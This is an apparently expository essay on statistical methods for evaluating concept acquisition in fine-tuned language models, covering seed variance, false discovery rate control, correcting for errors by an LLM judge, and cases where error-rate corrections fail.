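Two fine-tunes on identical data can differ because of the random seed, which sets the order of the documents and the initial values of any added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. On the same benchmark, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, the largest of which was 6.3 points. They discovered it only after weeks of building five more datasets because fine-tuning hadn't raised the score. They calculate that confirming that 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs of each version. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the number needed could be quite different.

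A confidence interval over test items doesn't include the variation between training runs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding training data seemed to reduce a model's error rate, and the confidence interval for the change excluded zero. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the model with three new seeds.

Suppose a model's score on sunk costs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 80%. Testing one run on 1,000 prompts estimates the recipe's average with a standard error of 5.2 points. Using 10,000 prompts reduces this only to 5.0, but splitting the original 1,000 evenly across five runs reduces it to 2.6. Related prompts, such as several questions about the same passage, add less information than unrelated ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding by Miller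 (2024) that standard errors that account for such clusters can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

Few runs are needed when the effect is large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to strengthen its preference for one sentence pattern with certain verbs. The gains ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 in five runs and from −0.02 to 0.06 in five controls.

The number of runs the team needs also depends on whether its claim is about this model or about the training procedure. The team needs only this model and enough prompts to show that the model labels sunk costs correctly. It also needs several controls to show that the fine-tuning caused a gain, and several fine-tunes as well to show that the dataset teaches the concept. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, calculate intervals for this last kind of claim by resampling both the runs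 and the test items, recomputing the average each time, and measuring how much it varies.

Because all fifty concepts share a run, the detector's errors on them are correlated. In the example with 20 flags, even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the amount these errors contribute to the standard error from 3.5 concepts to about 8.4. Correlation also loosens the bound on the false alarm rate. If twenty controls tested on fifty concepts produce no false alarms, the bound is below 0.3% when all 1,000 results are independent, but still 13.9% when false alarms come from occasional bad runs in which the detector flags everything.

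### Naming the acquired concepts

A corrected count estimates how many concepts the model acquired, but not which ones. To identify them, the team can calculate a p-value for each concept, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the model had not acquired that concept. If the team accepts every concept with a p-value below 0.05, it should expect 2.5 false discoveries from a model that acquired none of the fifty.

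Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × q

and accepts every result up to that rank. Here q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate. Their example is a heart attack trial with 15 comparisons. With q = 0.05, the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, is below (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.013, and no later one meets its limit, so the procedure accepts four results. The stricter Bonferroni rule compares every p-value with 0.05/15 = 0.0033 and accepts three, leaving out the reduction in deaths.

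The team can get its p-values from control models. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) similarly identifies documents a model trained on by comparing each document's score with those of documents known to be absent from the training data. If k of n controls score at least as high as the fine-tuned model on a concept, the p-value is (k + 1) / (n + 1). With 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. At q = 0.1, the procedure would then accept nothing unless the fine-tuned model outscored every control on at least 24 of the fifty concepts. Accepting a single concept would take 499 controls. The team can reduce this number by pooling scores across concepts or assuming a shape for their distribution, but the p-values then depend on that assumption.

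*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the procedure to 166 tests and accepts 77. It notes that the guarantee holds for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence, and that the procedure doesn't identify which of the 77 are false. The limit applies to an average over many repetitions, so with strongly correlated concepts, a rate of 5% could mean no false discoveries in 19 runs and only false discoveries in the twentieth.

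Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use a version that works however the tests depend on each other. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative scores whose average is at most 1 when there is nothing to discover. They tested it on language models searching other models for patterns of behaviour, which resembles an investigator agent guessing what a model has learned. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Testing each pattern on new queries and applying the e-value procedure reduced this to about the 10% target, but also reduced the number of true patterns found by 36% on average.

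The procedure leaves out acquired concepts that lack strong enough evidence, so the number of accepted concepts is not an estimate of how many the model acquired. For example, a list of 12 accepted concepts may have few false entries even though the model acquired 21.

### Errors by the language model that grades answers

A judge model also has a sensitivity and a specificity, so the same correction applies. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If the control gets 50% of the sunk cost problems right and the fine-tuned model gets 70%, this judge will accept 60% of the control's answers and 72% of the fine-tuned model's, so the true gain of 20 points will appear to be 12.

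To measure the judge's error rates, people label a sample of the answers it graded. Using the same rates for both models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. A different method, which calibrated the judge separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so its grades contained little information that any correction could use.

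Fine-tuning on fifty fallacies could easily create such a difference. The fine-tuned model may have picked up the confident wording of its training articles, which may lead a judge to accept more of its wrong answers. The team should therefore have people label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

Using human labels to correct a judge's scores isn't always better than using the labels directly. For a model whose true score is 50%, correcting the judge above with labels on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers leaves an uncertainty of about ±9 points, even if the judge grades unlimited answers. Using 200 human labels directly gives about ±7. By the criterion of Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must grade about 85% of each correctly to be the better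 choice at this score. The warehouse problems avoid this issue because arithmetic determines the right answer.

If the validation study used the same judge as part of the detector, the detector's sensitivity and specificity already include the judge's mistakes, so correcting for them separately would count them twice.

### Partial acquisition

Everything so far treats each concept as either acquired or not. In the experiments with invented names, learning varied continuously around a single peak, with no gap to suggest a natural cut-off. If the scores look like this, the team should report the gain for each concept with an interval, and give the number of concepts acquired at two or three cut-offs chosen in advance.

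Partial learning also affects the corrected count. A detector might flag 95% of strongly acquired concepts and 50% of weakly acquired ones. If two-thirds of the acquired concepts in the validation study were strong, its overall sensitivity there was 0.8. If only one-third are strong in the model under test, its sensitivity is 0.65, and 20 flags correspond to about 27 acquired concepts instead of 21.

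A yes-or-no answer makes sense when someone has to decide, for example, whether to write more documents about a concept. The cut-off should then reflect the performance that decision requires.

### Combining tests that disagree

Suppose a model scores 0.95 with a probe for sunk costs, 0.90 on recalling the definition and 0.31 on the warehouse problems. The average, 0.72, doesn't describe anything the model can do, and a model that scored 0.72 on all three would be quite different. Each test measures a different one of the five claims about learning, so the team should report the scores separately and decide in advance which claim its count of concepts is about.

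Combining scores makes sense when the tests measure the same thing. Niu and colleagues combine several statistics from each passage of a document, then combine the results across passages. This is reasonable because all the statistics are evidence about whether the model trained on that document. Similarly, the team could average the scores on two sets of classification items that differ only in subject matter.

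If the claim requires success on more than one test, the team can use a rule instead of an average. With two tests that each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and independent errors, the results are:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if both tests are positive | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Flag if either test is positive | 0.96 | 0.81 |

In practice, errors in the two results are rarely independent, because a misleading test item can affect both. The team should therefore test the combined rule as a single detector in the validation study.

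### When the correction fails

If sensitivity + specificity equals 1, the detector flags acquired and unacquired concepts equally often, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in either rate produce large errors in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as −2.9 acquired concepts from 3 flags with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. This can happen by chance with so few concepts, but it may also mean that the error rates are wrong for this model.

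Wrong error rates are the main danger. The correction still works if the model under test acquired many more or fewer concepts than the validation models, but the detector has to make mistakes at the same rates on both. Model organisms may not satisfy this condition, given how much detection varies between training recipes even at similar expression rates. The estimates change quickly when it fails:

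| Actual error rates on the model under test | Acquired, if 20 are flagged | Acquired, if 10 are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.8 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| Sensitivity 0.4, specificity 0.9 | 50 | 16.7 |

Edwards and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over a range of plausible error rates, leaving out combinations that are inconsistent with the data. For example, with 20 flags and a specificity of 0.9, the sensitivity can't be below 0.4, because a lower value would imply that the model had acquired more than the fifty concepts in the set.

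If the team taught the model a random fifty of a hundred concepts, it can check the detector's specificity on that same model by running the detector on the other fifty and counting the flags. Five flags would support a specificity of 0.9, and ten would suggest 0.8, although the model may have improved on some of those concepts through training on related ones. Sensitivity has no equivalent check, because that would require knowing which concepts the model had acquired. If the team can only place the sensitivity between 0.6 and 0.8, then 20 flags among the fifty taught concepts and a specificity of 0.9 mean that the model acquired between 21 and 30 of them, before allowing for chance.
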